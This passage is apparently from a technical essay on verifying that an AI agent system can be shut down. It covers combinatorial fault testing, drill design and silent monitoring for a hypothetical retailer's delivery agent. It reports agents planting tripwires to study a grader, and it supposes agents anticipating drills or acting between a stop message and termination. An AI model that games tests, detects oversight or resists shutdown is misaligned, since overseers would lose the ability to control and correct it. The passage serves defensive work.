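A disabled layer may return an error, or it may report success and do nothing. The second failure is more dangerous because the operator has no reason to try something else. Allowing for both failures raises the number of states from 64 to 729.

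Other conditions are not in the table. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) examined "Mandelbugs", faults that depend on indirect factors such as timing or the state of the surrounding system. These tended to need more conditions to trigger them than ordinary faults did, and combinatorial tests find them reliably only if the indirect factors are present. For the retailer, that means running some tests with an overloaded network, a full delivery queue or an engineer who doesn't answer the phone.

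The six tests also do not yield a failure rate, because the designer chose their states for coverage rather than by how often they occur. The 59 or 299 clean runs that support a statistical claim have to resemble real stops.

### Two orders out of 720

The operator can trigger six layers in 720 different orders, but two runs are enough to put every pair of layers in both orders. The first run can use any order, and the second reverses it. If revocation comes before isolation in the first run, it comes after isolation in the second.

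This coverage can be misleading. Suppose the first run follows the order of the table's columns, from the stop message to the removal of computing power. The reverse run begins by switching off the servers, so C's process has already ended when the network staff isolate it. Isolation still comes before the command to end the process, but the retailer cannot tell whether isolation blocks that command, because there is no process left to end. The retailer needs another run in which it isolates the network first and keeps the servers on.

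Some faults also depend on the order of three or more steps. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes sequence covering arrays, in which every possible order of a given number of events appears at least once, possibly with other events in between. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits the idea to Kuhn and Higdon. Taking three layers at a time gives 120 ordered combinations, and running all the layers in one order and then in reverse covers 40 of them. Covering all 120 takes at least six runs, because any three layers have six possible orders and each run tests only one.

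Testing the steps in every order still doesn't cover the delays between them. If termination comes one second after the stop message, an agent has little time to react, but a minute might be enough for C to fill the delivery queue.

### A copy or the live system

Most runs with disabled layers should be done on a copy of the system, where a failed shutdown harms nobody. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment, but using AI systems as attackers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

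A copy lacks the outside parties, though. The retailer can imitate the delivery company's queue, but only the behaviour it already knows about. The copy also doesn't test real staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends rehearsing shutdown and restart, and prefers realistic simulations to exercises where people only talk through a plan.

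Large internet companies have gone further and tested their live systems, as Facebook did in its storm drills. A disaster-recovery drill succeeds if the service keeps running, but a shutdown drill has to stop the whole system, so the retailer would have to arrange for people to book deliveries and process returns by hand during the test. That preparation is worthwhile anyway, because staff who cannot work without the agents may hesitate to stop them.

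A live drill can also set off real events. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North America's air defence command, and American fighters took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, as Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts. Labelling every planted task as a test would reduce this risk, but agents could then easily recognise the tasks. It is safer to choose tasks that are harmless even if everyone believes they are real, and to have the observer keep the list of their identifiers.

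A reasonable compromise is to run the disabled-layer tests on the copy and an ordinary combined stop on the live system every few months. The live result also shows how closely the copy matches the live system. If the copy stops in 40 seconds and the live system takes six minutes, the retailer should not rely on the other results from the copy until it can explain the difference.

Both sets of results go out of date. Lu requires new checks when the relevant configuration changes, but also argues that teams should be able to reuse earlier evidence and focus on what changed. Lu leaves open which findings can be reused, calling this a research challenge. Some cases are fairly clear. If the retailer gives C a new tool, it needs to update the inventory and plant a task that uses the tool. If it changes the administrator login that several layers share, it should repeat the whole set of tests.

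### Agents that recognise a drill

War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that during OpenAI's July incident, some agents planted hidden tripwires to observe what they took to be the grader and passed the results to other agents. They were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to survive a shutdown drill, but agents that can study a grader could probably also learn about a scheduled drill from a calendar.

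Lu's design for silent monitoring removes some of the clues. The monitor collects records through a one-way channel, does not query the agent or change its inputs, and never stores its findings where the agent can read them. The retailer could also have a separate system pick a random time for each drill. Lu accepts that an agent may still recognise monitoring, and concludes that the controls have to work even if it does.

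Using the same combined stop for routine software updates would make drills hard to tell from maintenance and produce many more test results. However, Knecht and colleagues found less interference when shutdown seemed routine, so some drills should use the wording and urgency of a real emergency.

The retailer can use the delivery queue to check whether drills are being anticipated. If the queue holds twelve bookings on an average afternoon but only one or two when drills begin, someone or something is preparing for them. It may be the staff rather than the agents, but either way the drills are easier than a real shutdown would be.

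### What each kind of test supports

The kinds of test form a ladder, on which each step supports a stronger claim about the whole system:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Each layer did its own job when someone last tested it | A fault that the test could not reach, a later change, or another layer that removes something this one needs |
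| Overlapping tests | Every listed link between a stop command and its effect works | A link missing from the drawing, or layers that interfere with each other |
| Combined tests | The listed system became quiescent in time, under the tested conditions, when the operator used all the layers | An unlisted agent or account, or agents that prepared for the drill |
| Combined tests with faults injected | When the disabled layers fail, the system still stops or the observer reports that it has not | An untested combination, a real failure unlike the injected one, or a shared cause that also disables the observer |

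The retailer's six passed component tests put it on the lowest step. Overlapping tests would show whether the identity service's notice reaches C, but each would run with the network up, so they would not reveal that isolating the network first cuts off the notice. A combined test that begins by isolating the network would reveal this.

The lower steps are still necessary when a higher one is run, because a system can pass a combined test with one layer broken if another layer works. Component tests would also catch the harness that requests a new key.

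The claim on the top step is the most useful in an emergency because it covers stops in which something has already gone wrong. It is also the easiest to overstate, because a failure staged for a test can be easier to notice than a real one. When the test team disables revocation by blocking a command, the operator sees an error and tries another layer. But if a real fault makes the identity service report success without revoking anything, the operator may move straight to restoring the system.

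Every claim above the lowest step also depends on the inventory being complete. If the inventory missed an account C held at a second delivery company, C could keep booking lorries while the retailer passed every test in the table.
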